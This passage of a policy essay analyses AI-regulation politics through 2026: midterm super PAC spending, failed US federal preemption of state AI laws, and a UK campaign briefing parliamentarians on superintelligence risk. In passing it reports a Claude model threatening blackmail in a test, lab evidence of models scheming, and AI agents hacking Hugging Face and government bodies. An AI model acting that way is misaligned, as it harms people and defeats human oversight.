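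However, all of these politicians had committed to AI regulation before they could see what happened to Bores. Deterrence would mainly affect people who had not yet taken a position, and a legislator who decides against writing a bill leaves the kind of gap in the record that troubled Bachrach and Baratz. Deterrence might also produce weaker bills, since an ambitious legislator can compare the RAISE Act's two versions and see fairly precisely what the industry will tolerate. State sessions in 2027 should provide better evidence, especially if former supporters of release bans or audits stop proposing them without giving another reason.

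### The national record

By November the two networks had spent a combined total of about $117 million. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), a syndicated report published just after the election.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Light federal rules in place of state laws | Stricter oversight |
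| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spent on the Bores race | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |
| Candidates who won seats | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Best-known success | Bores's defeat | Wiener's and Rutinel's victories |
| Best-known failure | Senator Darline Graham's defeat in South Carolina | Bores's defeat |

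Leading the Future's success rate of 85% looks impressive beside Public First's 59%. But many of its candidates were in safe seats, and some had hardly any record on AI. To judge its influence, one would need to compare its wins with the number its candidates would have won without it:

expected wins = safe candidates × their chance of winning + close candidates × their chance of winning

Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 of the 48 candidates each had a 98% chance of winning and the other 8 had even chances. Without any help, they would win 40 × 0.98 + 8 × 0.5, or about 43 seats, on average. The actual total of 41, with two races still open, could therefore have occurred even if the money had no effect.

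Close races are more informative, and Leading the Future did badly in them. WIRED found that most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The group and a linked committee spent more than $4 million on Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. The group's Republican candidates in competitive House seats in Montana and North Carolina also lost. But Democrats did very well across the country that year, and Public First's losing candidates also included several Republicans, so these defeats may have had little to do with AI.

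At the end of June, CNBC found that candidates backed by Public First had won 10 of 11 races, with Bores the only loss, while those backed by Leading the Future had won 25 primaries and lost one. Both groups had concentrated on primaries, where fewer people vote and many voters do not know the candidates. That is a sensible use of money, because in a district that always elects the same party, the primary effectively chooses the member of Congress. It also lets outside groups claim credit for a safe seat in November after helping a candidate who would probably have won the primary anyway.

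Both networks then largely stayed out of the general election. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept that HR NEWS summarises. The Intercept attributed this to the industry seeing how unpopular data centres and AI had become. In exit polls, 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. This kind of question overstates how much an issue matters to voters, because they can call any number of issues a major factor, but candidates would still have had reason to avoid open support from the AI industry.

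The attack on Bores also cost Leading the Future donations. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI staff objected, and Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. The group could not count on the politicians it helped, either. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, and Donalds then supported state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, said after winning that AI could "destroy our kids" and called for federal guardrails.

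### When the people giving the warning have more money

Supporters of AI safety rules had more money than the industry in Manhattan and slightly more across the country, but they still lost the race they cared about most. The contest over Bores therefore does not fit the usual picture of a rich industry defeating campaigners who have little except evidence. The result weakens any claim that industry money alone defeated him, and it should make both sides more modest about what election spending can achieve.

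Olson's theory can explain where the money came from, because both networks depended on a few rich donors. But those donors did not all want the same thing from regulation. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and could gain from rules that its rivals find harder to meet, though that does not show that its concern about safety is insincere. Public First Action does not publish a list of its donors. Carson denied that it was a tool of Anthropic and said it had raised $30 million from nonprofit groups before the company gave anything. But by September, half of its $80 million had come from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Voters therefore had some reason to ask who was funding its warnings about AI companies.

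Spending in one race is also a poor measure of power. Leading the Future still had $31.5 million in July (Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026)), so it could have matched much of the money behind Bores. More importantly, Hochul had removed the ban on releasing dangerous models six months before anyone voted, in private negotiations that few voters could have followed. Culpepper's theory of quiet politics predicts that business will do best in such conditions.

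Equal budgets would not give the two sides equal chances in Congress either, because blocking a bill is easier than passing one. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told supporters of AI regulation that it "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

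## The attempts to stop states from regulating AI

In California and New York, companies that disliked a bill only had to stop or weaken it. In Washington they wanted preemption, a federal measure that overrides state laws on the same subject, so they needed a new law and their opponents only had to block it. Their allies in the White House and Congress tried to attach preemption to two large bills in 2025. When both attempts failed, President Trump issued an executive order and then a plan for new legislation. By early December 2026, Congress had still not passed preemption. Evidence that AI was harming children helped a good deal to block it, while warnings of catastrophe seem to have helped much less.

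### The ten-year moratorium

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's main tax and spending bill by one vote. One provision would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, without replacing them with federal rules. According to *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, the provision would have halted more than 1,000 bills then before state legislatures.

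The provision was in a budget bill because the Senate can pass such bills by a simple majority, without the 60 votes it usually needs to end debate. But the Byrd Rule requires everything in a budget bill to be mainly about federal spending or revenue, so Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on $500 million of new grants for broadband and AI. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that this backfired. Opponents warned that states could also lose their share of an existing $42 billion broadband programme, which gave senators a new reason to worry about the ban.

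Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the most outspoken Republican opponent of the ban. On 29 June she agreed with Cruz to cut it to five years and exempt state laws that protected children online or stopped AI from imitating artists. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, 130 organisations then pointed out that the exemption covered only laws that placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A court could have decided that many child-safety laws failed that test. Cruz would not remove the words, so Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell proposed removing the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 for their proposal early on 1 July.

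That margin exaggerates the opposition. The provision had seemed likely to pass shortly before the vote, and Cruz himself voted to remove it once he had lost. Republicans held 53 seats and the vice president could break a tie, so if every Democrat opposed the provision, the outcome depended on whether four Republicans would join them.

### Who opposed it

State officials had the most direct reason to object, because they would have lost some of their own power. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* reports that the opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states. In their letter to congressional leaders, the Republican governors (2025) praised the rest of Trump's bill but complained that this "one small portion" threatened to undo states' work. Olson's theory helps explain why state officials were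 so effective. Like the companies, they were a concentrated interest, and they already had staff, national associations and access to senators.

Child-safety groups wanted to keep state rules on chatbots and social media because Congress had repeatedly failed to pass its own. Musicians wanted to keep Tennessee's 2024 ban on unauthorised AI imitations of a performer's voice. Many conservatives distrusted technology companies, which they accused of censoring them during the pandemic. The Associated Press's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* reports that the activist Mike Davis went on Steve Bannon's show and urged viewers to call their senators about an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists".

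AI-risk groups feared losing the only American laws likely to bind frontier developers. New York's legislature had just passed the RAISE Act, and California was considering SB 53. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also argued against the moratorium in the New York Times that June. He opened with his company's finding that its model Claude had threatened blackmail in a test, which was probably the most prominent use of laboratory evidence in the dispute.

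### The defence bill

Supporters tried again in November 2025 with the annual defence bill. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, led the effort, which targeted rules in New York and California. Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a federal standard that would override state laws, according to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal (2025).

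Many of the same opponents objected again. The Republican governors of Arkansas, Utah and Florida criticised the plan, and attorneys general from 36 states and territories wrote to Congress against it. Members of the defence committees in both chambers also resisted because they had little reason to risk their own bill over a dispute about AI. On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption. In remarks quoted by PYMNTS, he added that it was a measure "you have to build a separate coalition on".

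In the summer, Davis texted Trump advising him to stay neutral, and the White House accepted the Senate's decision without much complaint. In November, Trump publicly asked for preemption and still lost. A lack of presidential effort therefore does not explain the failures very well.

### How much the evidence of danger mattered

The concessions supporters offered are a good guide to which opponents they feared. Cruz offered exemptions for children's safety and for artists. Trump later told his advisers to exempt child-safety laws from the preemption law they were drafting. Neither offered to exempt laws about catastrophic risk, which suggests they expected to win without the AI-risk groups' support.

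Opponents' own explanations support this. Blackburn said the compromise could let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). Cantwell mentioned robocalls and deepfakes. The attorneys general wrote about scams, chatbots that fed people's delusions, and AI tools "engaging children in highly inappropriate ways" (JURIST, 2025, *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation*). Even Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that works on AI safety, gave most of the credit to others. Its statement on the defence bill, *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* (MacKenzie), lists state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers.

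Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene came closest to the AI-risk groups' argument. According to the Associated Press, she wrote that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in a decade, so tying states' hands could be dangerous. Greene had voted for the House bill and said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was in it. She changed her position once she learned of it, much as the awareness theory predicts. But she had missed a clause in a bill of more than 1,000 pages, and she learned of it too late to affect the House vote.

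States' rights gave Republicans a respectable reason to oppose their leaders, but it can't have been their only reason. In the same month that the House passed the moratorium, Senate Republicans voted to cancel California's strict rules on car emissions, so they were willing to override a state when they disliked what it was doing. Adam Thierer, the policy analyst who first proposed the moratorium, told the Associated Press that many Republicans' hostility to large technology companies was "the differentiating factor". Evidence of everyday harm probably added to that hostility, through years of published accounts of what social media and chatbots had done to children.

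The Senate budget process nearly let supporters pass the moratorium without any Democratic votes. It also helped opponents, because it made Cruz attach the moratorium to broadband money and allowed Blackburn to force a separate vote on it. The moratorium would probably still have failed if AI-risk groups had stayed silent, but without pressure from child-safety groups, Blackburn might well have kept her deal with Cruz.

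### What the executive order can do

Trump signed his order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. A president can instruct federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law. Congress can override a state law, and so can an agency if Congress has given it that power. A judge can block one that conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. The order therefore consists mostly of ways to put pressure on states.

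| Instruction in the order | What it could achieve | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | A court could block a law, if a judge agreed | Set up in January 2026; the department joined one company's lawsuit and backed another |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" laws | Identifies targets but changes no law | Due in March 2026 and unfinished in May |
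| Loss of some broadband money for states on the list | Makes a law expensive to keep | About $20 billion still on hold at the end of June |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement on laws that alter AI's "truthful outputs" | Companies could cite it in court, but judges need not accept it | Proposed in July |
| Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard | Could override state rules, if the commission has the authority | Stalled in May |
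| Draft law for Congress | Preemption, if Congress passed it | Published as a framework in March |

Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 over a law meant to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and health care. Two weeks later the Justice Department asked to join the case, arguing that the law itself required unconstitutional discrimination, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law*. On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Colorado's governor signed a weaker replacement that relies on notifying people. The case may have hurried him, but he had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024, and the state had already postponed it once. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, points out that when the FTC proposed its statement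 in July, it singled out the original law, which Colorado had already repealed.

In August the department also supported xAI's suit against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026)). The order's exemption for child safety would not have helped Minnesota, because it applied only to the law that Trump's advisers were drafting, not to lawsuits. Neither case concerned catastrophic risk. The administration also planned to argue that some state laws unconstitutionally regulate business in other states, but in 2023 the Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument against California's pork rules.

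The threat to withhold money had quicker effects. Missouri planned to spend $800 million of its $1.7 billion broadband allocation on building networks, which left $900 million at risk. Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) reports that some Missouri legislators hesitated over a bill to ensure that a person or company was always liable for harm caused by AI. If the bill had even a 5% chance of costing the state that money, the expected loss was $45 million. House Democrats called the condition "blatantly unlawful", and the agency in charge said it would affect only a handful of states. But while nobody knew which laws would be on the list, a cautious legislator had reason to avoid any that might be.

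In Louisiana, legislators withdrew or stopped work on four bills after the governor's office told them that the White House objected. Even Doug Fiefia of Utah withdrew his AI transparency bill, though he plans to bring it back. Nondecisions like these are usually hard to observe, but legislators in Missouri and Louisiana told reporters why they were holding back. The order probably kept a few state bills from becoming law, though it didn't directly change any existing state law.

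### The framework of March 2026

Thierer told Roll Call, in *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026), that the main objection to the moratorium had been that "you can't preempt something with nothing". On 20 March the White House offered a four-page framework for a federal law. States would keep their general laws against fraud and harm to children, and their authority over where data centres go and over their own use of AI. But they "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). SB 53 and the RAISE Act would have been among the laws most at risk, because they regulate how companies develop frontier models.

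Republican leaders planned to combine preemption with a package of children's online safety bills, as PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reports. This was a sensible way to split the coalition that had beaten them twice. But they still needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and Democrats such as Josh Gottheimer complained that the framework did not hold AI companies accountable.

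In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and undergo independent audits every six months (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)). Nobody had offered AI-risk groups anything comparable in 2025, so lawmakers were evidently taking their concerns somewhat more seriously. The draft still stalled over its preemption of state laws. After Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan rewrote a later version, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only weaker state laws.

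States meanwhile kept legislating. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found in June that legislators had retreated from broad rules on bias and were writing narrower bills about chatbots, employers and catastrophic risk. As more states pass laws, more of them have a law to defend. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, said in May that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption" (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026)).

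### Blocking a law and passing one

When the moratorium failed, few Americans considered AI the country's most important problem. The moratorium's opponents did not need many voters to care, because they needed only four Republican senators besides the Democrats. To pass a federal safety law in the same Congress, they would have needed 13 Republican senators to reach 60 votes, a majority in the Republican-controlled House, and Trump's signature. The same amount of public concern could therefore be enough to stop preemption but far too little to pass a safety law.

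People who want to block a bill also don't have to agree on an alternative. After the vote, Cruz still wanted preemption, Blackburn wanted Congress to pass child-safety and privacy laws first, and Cantwell wanted a federal framework that would promote American leadership in AI and protect consumers. The 99 votes did not amount to support for regulating frontier AI. In September 2026, 26 attorneys general asked Congress to create a comprehensive framework for AI immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). Minnesota's Keith Ellison had also signed the letter against preemption, but that letter asked Congress only to leave preemption out of a bill.

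Each side will have many ways to block the other's AI legislation in the Congress that meets in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives Democrats 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Companies that want preemption will need Democratic support in both chambers. Democrats who want strict federal rules will need four Republican senators to end debate, and if Trump vetoes the bill, they will need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 more votes in the House to override him. If neither side succeeds, the state laws will remain in force.

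## Briefing British parliamentarians about superintelligence

In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI started with legislators who mostly knew little about AI. They had no particular stake in it, unlike the state officials, parents and musicians in the coalition that defeated preemption. From December 2024, ControlAI's staff met the legislators, told them that superintelligence might cause human extinction, and asked them to call publicly for regulation. By May 2026, 125 had done so. This is the closest thing to a direct test of the awareness theory on AI risk. But ministers rejected the two main measures that the group's supporters brought to Parliament, and moved towards regulation only after a summer of AI hacking incidents.

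### How the briefings worked

ControlAI is a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), describes an "awareness gap" in which most decision-makers do not know that superintelligence might end humanity, and argues that countries will not make the sacrifices needed to prevent this until decision-makers know. Under the group's Direct Institutional Plan, which aims to close this gap, staff design specific policies, then try to inform everyone with a part in the democratic process, including legislators, civil servants and journalists, and ask them to take a public position.

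In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, describes first contacting most parliamentarians by cold email. Approaching only members with a known interest in AI proved slow, so the adviser also wrote to others, followed up relentlessly, and tried to end each meeting by asking for an introduction to a colleague.

The briefing lasted about 45 minutes. García Martínez began by handing over the 2023 extinction statement and letting the parliamentarian read the names of the scientists and AI executives who had signed it, because an unknown campaigner has little authority to claim that AI could cause extinction. García Martínez then explained why developers do not fully understand their own models, presented some laboratory evidence of models scheming, and compared AI with bridges and medicines, whose makers must first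 show that they are safe. Starting with the signatures was sensible because legislators may discount what a lobbyist tells them, as in the experiment on veterans' bills. However, some parliamentarians suspected the executives of advertising their products.

Staff then asked the parliamentarian to sign a short statement. It repeated the extinction warning, called superintelligence a danger to national and global security, and urged Britain to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour had made that promise in its manifesto. It won the 2024 election but had not introduced a bill more than a year later, a delay that *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025) attributes to competing priorities. Signing was therefore easier for a Labour member than the mention of extinction suggests, because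 it meant asking party leaders to keep their word. Once parliamentarians had signed, staff encouraged them to speak publicly and to take action in Parliament.

The meetings uncovered a lot of ignorance about AI. García Martínez estimated that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with it, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One aide said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", and one parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous. MPs usually have three to five staff, many of whom spend their time on constituents' problems, so nobody in the office had time to study the subject.

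### What the sign-up rate can show

The fullest figures come from a post on the Effective Altruism Forum in which lgonza and a co-author assessed the campaign. By 5 May 2026, about three full-time staff had held more than 160 meetings, including one with the prime minister's office. Of the 125 signatories, 93 sat at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. Among people who had not supported the campaign before a meeting, about 48.5% signed.

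The briefings cannot explain all 125 signatures. If all 160 meetings had been with different people who had not yet signed, a signing rate of 48.5% would have produced about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so signatories must have signed by email or before their meeting. Some were responding to constituents, but lgonza attributes only five to ten signatures to the 10,000 emails constituents sent.

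The rate also doesn't show how a briefing would affect a typical member. It leaves out everyone who never answered the emails, and people who agree to discuss extinction for 45 minutes are probably more open to the idea than those who don't. The rate had also risen from about one in three in May 2025. The staff may have improved their pitch, but AI was also in the news more, and later signatories could see that respectable colleagues had already signed. ControlAI could learn more about the effect of its briefings by contacting members in a random order and comparing what the early and late groups said and did in Parliament before the late group was contacted.

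Still, in-person briefings reached people whom other methods would have missed. Few American state legislators opened Kalla and Porter's website, though it did not ask them to commit to anything. People had wrongly warned ControlAI at the start that no legislator would sign such a strongly worded statement.

### The comparison with other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it recruited parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate, with fewer resources and advantages than any of them. They also recommended that donors give it more money. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI had a chance to comment on their draft. They disclosed this and invited criticism.

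Much of ControlAI's apparent lead comes from counting members of the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures. The Commons matters most for passing a law. The 93 Westminster signatories were split almost equally between the two houses, so about 47 were MPs. Ranking the campaigns by MPs recruited per year gives a different order.

| Campaign | MPs who signed | Time taken | MPs per year | What they supported |
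|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | About 47 | 16 months | About 35 | Statement on superintelligence |
| Zero Hour | 192 | 5.5 years | About 35 | A climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 months | 87 | A referendum on the European Union |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | About 118 | A parliamentary motion for a climate law |

On this measure ControlAI did about as well as Zero Hour and much worse than the other two, though its subject was harder. When it started, only one sitting legislator anywhere had signed a statement on extinction from AI, according to lgonza, whereas 61% of the British public already wanted a referendum on Europe before the People's Pledge began. Signing a motion is also easy for an MP. ControlAI's record is impressive for three people with no contacts, but it does not show that briefings are faster than other methods.

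The Big Ask is the most useful comparison because it ended in a binding law. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, more than 100 organisations joined the coalition, and the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch. ControlAI had persuaded a small part of Parliament with far less public pressure.

### 160 meetings and 530 meetings

According to the same post, British ministers had at least 530 meetings about AI with the AI industry or its supporters from October 2024 to December 2025. The science and technology department alone held 314, and heard from nearly nine industry voices for every one from outside the industry. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, more than the 28 that everyone outside the industry had combined. ControlAI had about one meeting with a minister across the whole government.

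Comparing the 530 with ControlAI's 160 would be misleading, as lgonza acknowledges. The companies met ministers, who decide policy, whereas ControlAI mostly met backbenchers, who can only press ministers. Ministers have to disclose their meetings but ordinary MPs do not, so nobody knows how often companies briefed the same backbenchers. Meeting companies is also part of a minister's job, and some of these meetings may have been about investment or government contracts. The fair comparison is 530 ministerial meetings to one, which suggests that the industry had much better access to the people who decide policy.

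### What Parliament did with the warnings

By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians supported the campaign. They included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a former environment minister, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. The campaign urged the prime minister, Keir Starmer, to resist American pressure against strict rules. His government replied that existing regulators already covered AI.

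Supporters also obtained two debates in the House of Lords. When Baroness Berger asked the government about superintelligence on 3 February 2026, Lord Leong answered that some experts expected AI to exceed human abilities by 2030, with significant effects on national security. He said the government would "legislate where necessary" without stifling innovation (Hansard (2026)). Since he cited these forecasts himself, ignorance of them probably doesn't explain the government's answer.

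For years, ministers had been able to draw on their own source of evidence, the AI Security Institute. Its technology chief, Jade Leung, also advised Starmer on AI (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, The Star, 2026). Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had told the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", but also that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). The evidence was still inconclusive. The House of Lords Library told peers in a briefing that experts agreed current systems could not undermine human control, though some of the abilities needed to do so were improving.

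On 18 March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, supported by 11 MPs from three parties, tabled an amendment that ControlAI had helped to draft. It would have changed the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government measure to protect essential services from hackers, to let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or AI system in an emergency. Data centres would have had to install shutdown equipment and hold regular exercises, but could have challenged an order in the High Court, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

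Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the Lords in September. The government rejected it on 11 September. "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", a spokesperson said, adding that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere (LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue* (2026)). This is a good reason not to rely on a British switch alone, but a switch could still help if a dangerous system were running in a British data centre.

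### Sobel's bill

Sobel went further on 8 September 2026 with a bill ControlAI had drafted to ban superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as any AI system that could seriously damage national security because it is able to overpower, evade or subvert the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. Anyone who built one intentionally or recklessly could go to prison for life. A company could face a penalty of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was more.

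The draft would also prohibit some work that leads towards superintelligence, including letting AI systems do a substantial part of AI research unless a person approved the aims and methods before each main stage. The largest companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, so this clause could affect them long before anyone built a superintelligence. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would probably have had the most to lose.

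Sobel introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher argue briefly for a new law, but the bill had little chance of passing without government support. The government said the same day that a ban was not the "right approach", though it was exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to change his mind (Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Burnham's government did not adopt the bill.

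Around the start of October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a different reason for refusing. He told a Labour conference event that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the electricity and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a technology lawyer who said Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer who trains on their work without permission, but a developer with licences for its data can train any model it likes.

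The government had a better argument available, which was that strict rules might make Britain lose access to the models it wanted to use and test. Britain has no company of its own that builds leading general-purpose models, so it depends on foreign firms. According to the Financial Times, Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the AI Security Institute, and Burnham was asked about this in Parliament on 9 September (LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*). But Anthropic's decision was also a reason to give the institute legal powers.

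### The change in autumn 2026

In mid-October, within weeks of rejecting the ban, the government added a clause to the cyber security bill that would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and penalise those that refused. Smith (2026) complained in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that Parliament would have hardly any time to examine the clause. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a narrower purpose, learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats, and says further regulations and consultation would follow.

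Two parliamentary committees wanted much more. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, called for an AI bill and a single AI regulator. It said a new law should prohibit, among other things, very powerful systems such as superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. On 18 November the Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade published "Guardrails for Growth". Former employees of AI companies had told the committee that contracts and financial penalties discouraged staff from raising concerns. Developers had told it that they would not release unsafe models, but each judged its own models by its own standards.

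The committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from the AI Security Institute. The regulator would be able to make companies submit their safety claims to independent checks, pause risky training, and delay or forbid a model's release (Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*). The rules would apply during development as well as after release. The proposal would have gone well beyond California's SB 53.

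Burnham told senior MPs on 30 November that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, at which AI might improve itself without human direction. He called for international agreement on four guardrails, listed in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*: people must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong; developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI must benefit the public. Burnham hopes that the G20 group of large economies will sign a "Manchester Compact" based on these guardrails at a summit in November 2027. He also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs.

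| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Does it bind AI companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement by 125 parliamentarians | Published | No |
| Emergency shutdown power | Government opposed | No |
| Sobel's ban on superintelligence | No government support | No |
| Powers to inspect and test models | Proposed in a bill still before Parliament | Only if the bill passes and ministers use it |
| "Guardrails for Growth" | Recommendations to ministers | No |
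| Manchester Compact | Proposal | No, and a G20 agreement would still need national laws |

The G20 works by consensus, so the United States can block the compact. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Associated Press, 2026). Burnham could pass domestic rules without Trump's agreement, and the Commons committee warned him not to let international talks delay them. In his evidence he promised to pass the cyber security bill, but he does not appear to have accepted the committee's call for a new AI law.

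### How much of the change was ControlAI's doing

ControlAI had more than 100 supporters by December 2025, but the government's position barely changed over the following winter and spring. That summer, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and Burnham replaced Starmer. By 4 September 2026, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). This was before Sobel introduced his bill or the 70 parliamentarians wrote their letter.

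The hacking incidents best explain the proposed legal powers. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that Lord Tarassenko cited the Hugging Face attack when he proposed giving the AI Security Institute a basis in law. The government put its own clause into a cyber security bill. Reports that AI agents had also attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada sustained the pressure to act. Officials could regulate in response to something that had already happened, as Newsom could in California after the hack.

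The new prime minister made AI more prominent by giving Narayan a seat in the Cabinet. But Burnham's government rejected the ban and the shutdown power two months after he took office, so his arrival alone cannot explain the change. He told MPs in November that it was "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had gained prominence since July (The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). The resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon in September contributed to this growth. Dario Amodei's essay the same month calling for slower development, which Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported, also contributed, because a minister can talk about restraint much more easily when the industry's leaders are asking for it.

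The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions came too late to cause most of the change. It forced some of the ministry's services offline in the last week of November, and Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. By then he had promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency, and the Commons committee had published its report. The attack probably made his warning more urgent and led him to order a review of every department's defences.

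The central claim of his evidence came from a letter by the AI Security Institute. The institute was highly uncertain, but believed that AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Its evidence had become stronger over the year. In December 2025 it had reported that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling about every eight months. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that by February the doubling time was under five months, and that the strongest models released since then were improving faster still.

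This gives some support to the awareness theory, because a leader seems to have changed what he said after hearing new evidence from experts he trusted. But those experts worked for the government and had direct access to him, an advantage few campaigners have. Burnham also asked the institute to publish its letter, so he may have wanted backing for a view he already held.

The clearest sign of ControlAI's influence is the timing of Burnham's G20 plan. On 11 September its supporters sent him a letter asking him to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, and within about three weeks he told his party conference that he would put AI "centre stage" at the G20. However, Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, had asked for a treaty two days before the letter, and the Bletchley summit was an obvious model for a British prime minister looking for a role in AI.

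The campaign probably changed Parliament more than it changed the government. Burnham's four guardrails do not include a ban on superintelligence, but the campaign made former ministers willing to publicly support warnings about extinction, and it had an amendment and a bill ready when the summer's incidents drew attention to AI. Without the campaign, ministers would very likely still have sought powers over AI in the cyber security bill, but they would have faced much less pressure to ban superintelligence.

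## The Coxon resignation and Washington's response in autumn 2026

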